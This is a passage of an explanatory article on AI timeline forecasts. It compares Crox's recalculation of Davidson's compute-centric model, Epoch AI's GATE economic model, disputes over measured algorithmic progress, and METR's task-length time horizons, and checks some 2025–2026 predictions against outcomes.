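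*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the review, offers the less charitable explanation that an institution commissioning a long report will tend to get one whose conclusion does not shock it. Nobody can rule this out, and Cotra's adjustment did go in the unsurprising direction. But she had little opportunity to pick a convenient number. She knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, a 2013 study of six mostly unrelated fields, and what she had heard of its results suggested a similar or slightly slower rate.

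### A requirement derived from present systems

Crox's second change did not use the brain at all. He started from the AI systems of late 2024 and asked how far they still had to go:

1. He estimated their effective compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1, whose size and training data are public, he multiplied six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, which gave about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Allowing for 3x a year in algorithmic progress since 2022 brought this to about 5 × 10²⁶. For OpenAI's o1 he used the price of access as a rough guide to its size and arrived at 10²⁷.
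2. He judged that such systems could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.
3. He took over Davidson's estimate of the distance from there to full automation. Davidson allowed two orders of magnitude for going from 1% of tasks to 20%, and four more for going from 20% to all of them. A system at 2.5% has about 5.3 of these six still to cover.
4. He added that distance to the present position: 10²⁷ × 10^5.3 is about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

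The result is nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure. Both figures are in FLOP at the efficiency of 2022 algorithms. The interactive model uses 2022 as its base year, whereas Davidson's written report uses 2020.

Crox anchors the new compute requirement to the fraction of a researcher's work that AI could already do, but the requirement still depends partly on biology. It uses Davidson's effective compute gap, which was based on seven considerations, including how animal behaviour changes with brain size.

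Crox measured the distance from present systems, so some errors cancel. If algorithms had improved 6x a year since 2022 instead of 3x, the effective compute of 2024 systems would be higher, but the requirement would rise by the same factor and the distance would still be 5.3 orders of magnitude. The rate of algorithmic progress affects his date only through future growth.

### What each change does to the date

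Crox ran the model with each change separately and then with both. The table compares his dates with those the basic relation gives when it starts from 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2024.

| Compute requirement | Yearly growth | Basic relation | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ (original) | 2.5x (original) | 23 years, to 2047 | 2040 |
| 10³⁶ (original) | 12x (new) | 8 years, to 2033 | late 2034 |
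| 2 × 10³² (new) | 2.5x (original) | 13 years, to 2038 | 2032 |
| 2 × 10³² (new) | 12x (new) | 5 years, to 2029 | late 2028 |

With the original growth rate, the model's feedbacks save six or seven years. Once AI can do about 6% of tasks in the economy and 20% of those in AI research, investors in the model respond by raising their spending sharply, and after that AI does a growing part of the research itself. When ordinary growth is only 2.5x a year, there is a long stretch in which this help can make a difference. (The true saving is larger still in the first row, because on its original settings the model would not have reached 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2024.)

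With growth at 12x a year, the feedbacks have much less time to work, and in the last row they save about a year. In the second row, the model's date is later than the simple division because the model allows training to use at most 10% of the world's computing hardware. Once developers reach that share, their physical computation can grow only about as fast as the hardware stock. Crox also entered the new growth rates cautiously. The model has no setting for algorithmic progress, so he raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4x a year and kept the assumption that each doubling of inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which together give efficiency growth of 3x a year.

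Some such limit is necessary because if training compute grew 4x a year until 2033, the largest run would use about 10³¹ physical FLOP. Crox expected electricity supply to become a constraint near 10²⁹, training data near 10³⁰ and communication delays inside data centres near 10³¹. The last row reaches about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2029, where the first of these constraints begins. If the requirement were even one order of magnitude higher, his date would hold only if compute kept growing at the full rate past the point where he expected growth to slow.

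The two changes overlap, so the years each one contributed can't be separated exactly. Crox credited the new growth rates with about half of the shift. That is right if the growth rates are applied first, since they then move the date five or six years earlier and the lower requirement moves it another six. If the lower requirement is applied first, it moves the date eight years earlier and the growth rates add only about three.

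Astral Codex Ten's review says that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030. It concludes that correcting the growth of compute and algorithms would have been enough to make Cotra's forecast look prescient. But the new growth rates alone gave late 2034. The rest of the change came from the lower compute requirement, which the review does not mention in this connection. A date of 2034 would still have been far better than 2050, so the review's main point about algorithms still holds. The claim that the requirement hardly mattered does not fit Crox's decomposition.

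*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* takes the opposite view, that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It also rejects the defence that her extreme anchors cancel out. It imagines a chief economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with the return of Christ at one end of the range and the arrival of aliens at the other, and argues that a prime minister would not be reassured to hear that the two balanced. The comparison is deliberately unfair, as the reply admits, but the objection is a good one, because a procedure that yields absurd tails gives little reason to trust the middle. The recalculation's only evidence on whether the middle was in fact wrong is Crox's new figure, which itself rests on a judgement.

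### How much weight the new requirement can bear

Crox had some evidence for his 2.5% figure. In METR's tests of July 2024, the best public models did about as well as a fairly skilled person working for 30 minutes. On a harder set of research engineering tasks that November, they matched human researchers given about four hours. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI expected automation of their work to begin with software engineering, where the models were strongest. None of this evidence directly measures a percentage of research tasks. As a check, Crox reckoned that 1% would imply researchers were willing to pay about $500 a month for AI tools, which seemed to him, if anything, too low.

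He thought 1% to 10% was reasonable. At 1% the requirement would be about 10³³ FLOP, and at 10% about 3 × 10³¹. With effective compute growing 12x a year, developers would reach the higher requirement less than a year and a half after the lower one.

The gap is the greater uncertainty, because nobody has measured it. Davidson estimated it before any AI could do a noticeable share of research work, and Crox allowed that the gap from 1% to 100% might be twelve orders of magnitude instead of six. That would add five or six years even at growth of 12x a year, and more if growth slowed. He also pointed out that the share of tasks is an awkward measure. If AI does 5% of researchers' former tasks very cheaply, they will use it to do far more of those tasks than before, and research may speed up by more than 5%.

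With the new inputs, the share of research tasks automated in the model jumped from a few per cent in 2024 to about 20% in 2025. Crox called this an artefact of the shape of the curve that relates effective compute to automation. Davidson had made the first few per cent very easy to reach, partly so that the model could handle gaps of different sizes, and he did not expect reality to follow the same shape. Going from nothing to 5% takes only a fourfold increase in effective compute. A smooth path through Davidson's two points, 1% and 20%, would give about 12% after a year of growth at 12x. Crox found that other shapes had little effect on the final date. Still, the whole compute requirement depends on where he placed present systems, and he placed them on the part of the curve that Davidson trusted least.

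For his scenarios Crox left the interactive model and used spreadsheets:

| Scenario | Share of research tasks in 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders of magnitude | continues at the measured rate | end of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | slows modestly | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | slows severely | about 2035 |

### Crox's expectations for 2025 and 2026

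The central scenario includes predictions for the end of each year, some of which could be checked by October 2026. Crox expected AI companies' revenue to grow between threefold and tenfold by the end of 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). That growth is near the bottom of his range. He thought Anthropic would probably reach the third of its AI safety levels, and in May 2025 the company applied that level's protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. He also expected OpenAI to release a model called o4, but the company released only a smaller version, o4-mini, before moving on to GPT-5.

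Crox's most important expectation was that AI would be able to do about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and at least 20% a year later. No published figure weights tasks by pay, as Davidson's model does. The closest comes from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, in which Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. As a rough substitute, this would make Crox's forecast too high for 2025 and about right for 2026. But Anthropic counts work that AI leads under human supervision, which is a stricter test than being able to do a task, and it used its own models to make the ratings.

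For 2026 he also expected a surge of investment and, with less confidence about the scale, mass layoffs in some industries that employers would attribute directly to AI. Investment did surge, with four American technology companies planning capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, up from $410 billion (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). There is less evidence of the layoffs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no wider job losses.

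One prediction about inputs was less accurate. With Crox's settings, the leading model of 2025 would use about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* reproduces an Epoch AI estimate of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, only two and a half times GPT-4's total. GPT-4.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI had found that it could also improve its models by letting them reason at length before answering.

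The reply argues that this use of computation after training explains much of the recent speed-up, and that it is the kind of change Yudkowsky had said Cotra's method would miss. A commenter there disagreed, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person and so cannot replace many orders of magnitude of training. The available estimate, from a 2025 Epoch AI analysis, supports the commenter on the size of the effect. It puts the move to reasoning models at the equivalent of ten times more training compute, which is one of the 5.3 orders of magnitude that Crox had remaining, or about eleven months of growth at his rate. That is still a large gain, and a count of training FLOP does not include it.

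### The dispute over algorithmic progress

The 3x that Crox used for algorithms comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study of language models. Two papers from late 2025 measured the same quantity in different ways and reached different conclusions about its size and meaning.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related capability to training compute:

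> capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability a model gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of its algorithms. Estimating k required models that differed in size but not in method, and enough data was available for only three families, all from Meta. Their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

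Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small change in it changes the estimate a lot. The first two Llama families give 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1, where capability rose less with size, gives 20x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1x (no progress) to 50x. Choosing the leading models by the quality of their algorithms instead of their capability moves the central estimate to 9x.

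Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to individual inventions. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the period, and the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten in total. Inventions they took from other papers added less than another factor of ten, leaving more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

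Experiments at different scales revealed most of the efficiency gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM, and its advantage grew with the amount of computation. The advantage was about 8 times at one level of performance in the experiments, 29 times at a better one, and about 77 times when extrapolated to the amount of training computation used in 2017. At the amount used in 2023, it is 352 times. Dividing computation better between model size and data, the Chinchilla result, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1x a year.

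The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the reconstruction's figures for 2023 are extrapolated across many orders of magnitude, and a small error in the measured slope would change them a lot. The experiments also did not cover improvements in training data, which may have been large, or anything after 2023, including reasoning models. A factor of 6.5 is still unexplained.

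The disagreement about the speed of algorithmic progress matters little for a forecast like Crox's. If physical computation grows 4x a year and the remaining gap is 5.3 orders of magnitude, the wait is 5.7 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 2.1x a year, 4.9 years at 3x and 3.8 years at 6x. The extremes of Ho and colleagues' range give 8.8 and 2.3 years.

Gundlach and colleagues' finding about scale is more serious because it affects the unit, effective compute, which treats a gain in efficiency as the same at every scale. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 for small models and 100 for large ones. A large model trained with this method on 10²⁴ FLOP then counts as 10²⁵ effective FLOP if researchers measured the gain on small models, and 10²⁶ if they measured it on large ones. No one can measure the gain at the scale of a requirement of 10³² or 10³⁶ FLOP at 2022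 efficiency, because no one has trained a model anywhere near that size with any method.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues examine a series of increasingly large transformers that activate only part of the network at a time. The efficiency of this series grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who uses an old baseline could therefore keep recording rapid algorithmic progress even if researchers discovered nothing new.

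Ho and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They assume in their equation that better algorithms raise b without changing k, and they did not have the data to test this in detail.

For dates in the next few years, the effect may be small, because developers are still increasing both computation and efficiency, and only the total matters. The effect matters more once spending slows. In Davidson's framework, and in forecasts such as *AI 2027* and Epoch AI's GATE, algorithms can keep improving after the growth of physical computation slows. But if most of the measured gains come from using more computation, algorithmic progress will slow as well. If physical growth drops from 4x a year to 2.5x, as Crox expected by about 2030, and algorithms still improve 3x a year, each further tenfold increase in the total takes 1.1 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, it takes 1.4 years.

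## The compute requirement in Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI measured most of the growth rates that Crox put into Davidson's model. In 2023 two of its researchers also proposed deriving the compute requirement from the measured performance of language models, without reference to the brain. But for GATE, the economic model it released in March 2025, Epoch used Cotra's 2020 estimate instead. GATE's default settings nevertheless put full automation in about 2034, about 16 years before Cotra's original median for transformative AI.

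### The direct approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much compute a model would need before a trained expert could no longer tell its work from a person's. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in human text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss cannot fall to zero, because human writing is not fully predictable. Researchers use scaling laws to estimate the lowest possible loss and how quickly a model approaches it as compute grows. The gap between the model's loss and this minimum measures how far its writing still differs from human writing.

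The excess also determines how much text a judge needs to detect the model. For an ideal judge, who knows how likely each token would be from the person and from the model, each token adds evidence equal, on average, to the excess. If the excess is 0.01 in natural-logarithm units, a judge who starts from even odds reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 460 tokens, because the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. For the model to go undetected for ten times as many tokens, its excess has to fall to 0.001. If every halving of the excess takes a hundred times more compute, that reduction takes between six and seven orders of magnitude more compute.

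The compute requirement therefore depends heavily on how long the imitated text has to be. Imitating a whole scientific paper might show that a model can do research, but imitating a few paragraphs would not. The requirement is somewhat lower when the judge is a human expert, who misses evidence that an ideal judge would use.

Barnett and Besiroglu presented the result as an upper bound on the compute required. A model that nobody can distinguish from an expert over a long piece of work can presumably do the work. But a model could also do the work in an obviously non-human way, which might take much less compute. The bound still assumes that scaling laws hold far beyond the largest models trained so far.

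*A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses this reasoning, gives a "hard upper bound" of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP with 2022 algorithms and a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP. The difference between the two led to a dispute in the comments on another post, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. A critic said the approach made upper-bound assumptions and then treated the result as an all-things-considered forecast. A defender of the approach denied this and gave a personal estimate centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

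In May 2023, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combined the method with projections of spending and algorithmic progress. It suggested that on current trends AI would have dramatic effects on science and economic growth within several decades. Epoch did not present this as its overall view either. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the model's inputs with those of forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. With the forecasters' inputs, the model still implied transformative AI by 2070, although they had given that outcome less than a 20% chance. They presumably rejected the assumptions behind the compute requirement, since slower growth alone did not produce so low a probability.

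### How GATE works

GATE (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) joins a compute forecast to a standard model of economic growth. In the model, investment buys effective compute, which determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Automation then raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. Davidson's model contains a similar loop, but there investors raise their spending sharply once AI can do a certain share of tasks, while in GATE an imaginary planner chooses the best level of spending for every year.

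GATE's first module turns investment into effective compute. The planner can buy chips, or pay for research on better chips or better algorithms. At 2025 prices, a dollar of hardware performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. Effective compute is this physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, which Epoch sets to 1 at the start of 2025. Unlike better chip designs, which only help with new purchases, better algorithms also raise the effective compute of chips already installed.

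Rapid expansion is expensive in the model, partly because a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. Chips also wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year. By default, algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as they were in 2025, and hardware at most 100,000 times as good per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency initially doubles every year, slower than the yearly tripling Epoch had measured for language models.

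The second module converts effective compute into automation:

> share of tasks automated = s + (1 − s) × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for inference (the computation used to run a finished model). T is the compute required for full automation, s is the share of tasks that machines already do, and C₀ is the threshold at which AI starts to automate more. Below C₀ the automated share stays at s, and above T it stays at 100%.

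Epoch's defaults are 10% for s and 10^36.5 effective FLOP, or about 3 × 10³⁶, for T, and C₀ comes to about 4 × 10³⁰. Epoch chose the threshold by reasoning that another decade of growth in training compute, about five orders of magnitude, might bring substantial automation. The distance from C₀ to T, GATE's version of Davidson's effective compute gap, is about six orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude automates roughly another 15% of all tasks. Epoch notes in the model's documentation that GATE does not specify which tasks are automated first.

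In GATE, a model can manage harder tasks if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, so extra inference compute can replace some training compute. By default, five orders of magnitude more inference can replace two and a half orders of magnitude of training. This lowers the training requirement for full automation from 3 × 10³⁶ to about 10³⁴ effective FLOP, but the tasks that rely on this substitution take more compute to run.

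GATE also calculates how many digital workers the remaining compute can supply. Epoch assumed that each worker would need 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest tasks, based on the recognition of printed characters, and 10²⁴ for the hardest, starting from the human brain. It put the compute available for running AI in early 2025 at 10²⁸ FLOP a year, which would support only 10,000 workers on the hardest tasks. GATE defines full automation as AI being able to do every task, so the date of full automation can come before AI actually does them all.

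In the third module, digital workers, human workers and ordinary capital produce the world's output. The tasks complement one another, so those that only people can do limit how much the others add to output. In an example close to the default setting, unlimited labour on a third of tasks multiplies output by only 2.25. People move to the tasks that AI cannot do yet, which eases the shortage of labour there. The planner then divides output between consumption and investment to maximise the welfare of a representative household over time, and the loop begins again.

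Epoch AI built GATE to show how these processes interact. Epoch AI describes the results as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts of AI or the economy, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. The model cannot test whether full automation is possible, because it assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task. It also assumes that AI can replace people in physical work without robots, which it would need in practice.

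### The source of the default requirement

GATE's default compute requirement is a rough central estimate that Erdil and colleagues took from Cotra's 2020 report. They call it highly uncertain and let users choose anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range that also comes from Cotra's distribution. They add no newer evidence for the estimate, although Besiroglu, who coordinated the project, and Barnett, who helped set the parameters, had developed the direct approach together.

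GATE's default requirement of 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP looks too high even if one accepts Cotra's estimate. Cotra counted FLOP at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE counts them at 2025 efficiency. At 3x a year, algorithms became about 240 times as efficient over those five years, so 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP in Cotra's units is about 1.3 × 10³⁴ in GATE's. Erdil and colleagues entered the figure without converting it. Even in 2020 terms, it was higher than Davidson's 10³⁶ and the roughly 10³⁵ at which Astral Codex Ten places the middle of Cotra's distribution.

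Some newer estimates fall below GATE's range. Crox's 2 × 10³² FLOP at 2022 efficiency is about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP at 2025 efficiency, two orders of magnitude below the range's lowest value. The personal estimate of 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms converts to about 10³¹ FLOP at 2025 efficiency. Neither estimate was for exactly GATE's milestone, which includes every physical task in the economy, so the different milestones may explain part of the gap. GATE's default also doesn't account for Cotra lowering her own estimate of the requirement in 2022.

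Epoch kept the default in its main follow-up, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). The paper, published that June, reports further tests that use the parameters from the March paper and change only the economic frictions.

### Two readings of the date

Epoch AI wrote in *GATE* (2025), its announcement of the model, that the world could gather enough effective compute to automate "most tasks within two decades". The AI Futures Project ran the model with its median parameters and got 2034 as the date of full automation. These estimates seem to conflict, since AI that can do every task should arrive after AI that can do most of them.

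Epoch's statement and the AI Futures Project's date are based on different runs of the model. Epoch's two-decade limit also covers slower runs with conservative settings, such as modest returns to research on chips and algorithms. The AI Futures Project's date comes from a single run at the default settings. Elsewhere in the announcement, Epoch says the economic gains arrive over roughly a decade as AI takes over more tasks, and a decade from 2025 is close to 2034.

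Under the default parameters, the largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has to reach about 10³⁴, an increase of 8.3 orders of magnitude. Growing that much in nine years, by 2034, requires average growth of about 8x a year, somewhat less than the 12x that Crox used.

The table applies that average pace to other requirements. The dates come from a simple calculation based on the distance to each requirement and the rate of growth, with GATE's allowance for inference. A full run of the model would give slightly different dates.

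| Requirement, at 2025 efficiency | Basis | Orders of magnitude of training still needed | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | Lowest value in GATE's range | 4.8 | 2030 |
| 1.3 × 10³⁴ | GATE's default, converted from 2020 algorithms | 5.9 | 2031 |
| 3 × 10³⁶ | GATE's default | 8.3 | 2034 |
| 10⁴¹ | Highest value in GATE's range | 12.8 | late 2038 |

Each order of magnitude added to the compute requirement delays the date by about thirteen months. Correcting the base year would bring the date forward by two to three years, and the full range of eight orders of magnitude corresponds to a spread of only nine years. At the growth rate of 2.5x a year in Davidson's original settings, the same range would correspond to twenty years.

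The model's own dates would probably be slightly further apart, because its training compute grows fastest at the beginning. The planner controls all the world's AI hardware, which by Epoch's estimate can perform 200 times as much computation in a year as the largest training run had used. If the planner used all of it for training for one year, training compute would grow by more than two orders of magnitude without any new chips. With the allowance for inference, that is almost enough to reach the threshold where further automation begins.

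### Predicted and actual investment

Epoch AI reported that investment in compute in GATE could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025. The increase is immediate at the default settings. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output.

Epoch starts with world output of $110 trillion. Capital spending by the four big American technology companies was about 0.4% of that in 2025, and their plans for 2026 come to about 0.7%. These figures leave out other companies and include some spending unrelated to AI, but neither adjustment could close a gap of this size. If spending kept growing at the rate planned for 2026, it would take about five years to reach a tenth of world output.

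Spending in GATE is so high because the model treats the results of that spending as known in advance. The program sets spending for every year at once over a 160-year horizon, and by default the compute needed to automate each share of tasks is known exactly. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even one year could be worth tens of trillions of dollars. An investor who was sure of that would accept years of heavy losses. Real investors lack that certainty, and a company that pays for the research cannot expect to collect all of the benefit.

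Potlogea and Ho tested both explanations. They first cut the effect of research spending to a tenth, to represent companies that capture only a small part of the value of their discoveries. This hardly changed investment in 2025. They then also made the planner uncertain, with a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. Investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still more than thirty times the actual spending of the four companies. They say they don't know the main reason for the remaining difference. They suggest possible regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots and conformism among investors, but investors may also have noticed something the model gets wrong. They also take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little, setting aside the harm AI might do.

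The test omits the most important uncertainty about the compute requirement. In GATE, every path the planner considers possible follows the true curve at first, and the wrong ones then level off. The planner is therefore unsure whether automation will be completed, but always knows how much compute the next step will take. An investor in 2025 could not tell whether full automation needed 10³³ FLOP or 10⁴¹. That uncertainty would make it hard to justify spending a quarter of world output on the attempt, and it may account for much of what the test left unexplained. It also weakens the case that investment is too low.

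### Growth, frictions and Ben Golub's review

In the default run, world output grows by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho considered the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. They then ran the model with uncertain investors, weaker rewards for research and workers who could never switch tasks. Growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and passes 30% around full automation.

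They concluded that shortages of human labour restrain growth less than they had expected. They also concluded that economists who are almost certain AI cannot cause explosive growth are too confident, as are people who are almost certain it will. Their tests add the frictions that critics had named but keep the default curve relating compute to automation, so they can't show whether that curve is wrong.

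In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised the model for separating better chips from better algorithms, which he believed no earlier growth model had done, and recommended the paper for publication. His only real disagreement was with the idea that an economy can accumulate digital workers. He thought it accumulates algorithms and the hardware that runs them, since a digital worker exists only while someone is using it.

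GATE assumes that the degree to which AI and human labour depend on each other stays fixed, which Golub saw as a significant limitation. AI that now does routine work for an experienced professional might later supervise or replace that person, so the relationship would change during the period the model covers. He thought this change might alter many of GATE's qualitative predictions, the kind Epoch considers most dependable.

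Golub also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other distortions that raise or lower investment. Companies might invest too little because others benefit from their discoveries, or too much because each hopes to win a monopoly. Since investment determines how fast effective compute grows, he thought such distortions could have large effects on the dates. He also wanted a clearer justification for the inference allowance, because the largest models generally cost the most per token to run, whereas GATE assumes that a larger model does a difficult task more cheaply. That allowance changes the requirement by two and a half orders of magnitude, or nearly three years at the pace used above. Golub did not discuss the 10^36.5 figure itself.

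### Erdil's longer timelines

Ege Erdil started the GATE project and built its first prototype, but he expected automation to come much later than it does in the model's default run. In early 2025 his median date for the automation of remote jobs was around 2055, about two decades after the default run's 2034 date. GATE's milestone is harder because it also includes physical work, so his disagreement with the default run is larger than that gap.

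Erdil's position is consistent because GATE's results are conditional on its type of model being right. GATE resembles Davidson's model, and in 2023 Erdil gave only even odds that such a model captured most of what mattered. The other possibility is that AI lacks abilities that more compute will not provide, and users cannot represent this in GATE by entering a higher compute requirement. Even the maximum requirement, 10⁴¹ FLOP, delays full automation only until the late 2030s at the pace used above.

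Accounting for two of the limitations that he and his colleagues list would also make the date later. GATE leaves out training data, which may be scarce or expensive for tasks that involve physical experience or experiments. It also treats all computation as interchangeable, although some steps of a training run have to wait for others. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ physical FLOP. In the default run, algorithms can become at most 10,000 times more efficient, so a training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP needs at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP, which is within that range.

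Other critics thought AI progress in GATE was too slow. Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers wanted the model to allow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that it hardly needs more chips. GATE can produce software gains of several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% in that year. The model therefore practically rules out an explosion confined to AI companies.

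## Task length as a measure of AI progress

In March 2025, METR published a measure of AI progress based on how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks an AI system can complete. The measure makes no reference to the brain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the length of these tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The AI Futures Project later based its forecasts on this trend, and METR has since measured a much faster one.

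### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Working out from examples how to convert one data format into another takes just under an hour. The horizon comes from four steps:

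1. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks researchers estimated the length instead.
2. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run programs and use tools. Automatic scoring marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
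3. METR fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. It read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and plotted that horizon against the model's release date.

The curve has the form

> probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The fit gives each model its own h and β. When t equals h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

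With natural logarithms, the curve reaches 80% when β × (log h − log t) is about 1.39. A model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and a β of 0.86 therefore has an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but had almost the same doubling time. The ratio can be larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

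A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the AI spends on them, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. The AI's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new results, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

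The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) across models from GPT-2 in 2019, at two seconds, to o3 in 2025, at 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues trusted this growth rate more than any single horizon, because tasks that happen to be easy for AI raise every model's result together. If all the horizons were ten times too long, a date extrapolated from them would be wrong by 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years.

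### Changes in the measured pace

METR revised its tasks in January 2026. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, and then tested 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 89-day doubling time and the original seven-month estimate cover different periods. METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023, and the doubling time over the whole series did not change. The pace rises from 1.9 to 3.3 doublings per year when the count starts in 2024, and then to 4.1 with the new tasks. About two thirds of the increase therefore comes from the choice of starting year.

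The other third comes from a change in the tasks used for measurement. With the revised tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Still, there were signs of acceleration before the revision. o3 was already well above the long-run trend in the original paper, and Astral Codex Ten noted in April 2025 that OpenAI's newest models matched the faster curve that the AI Futures Project had predicted days earlier.

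In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme slope. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026). A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every 89 days, it delays an extrapolated date by only about a month.

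METR's next large revision came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That is slower than doubling every 89 days but almost twice the pace in the original paper.

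### Why forecasters preferred it to the brain

METR can measure a new model's time horizon within a few weeks of gaining access to it, whereas no result from a new model could directly confirm or refute Cotra's brain-based compute requirement.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, shows how a forecaster could use task length. He had seen reasonable arguments that very fast progress would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than in earlier years but had not jumped, and estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025 and every 185 days in 2024.

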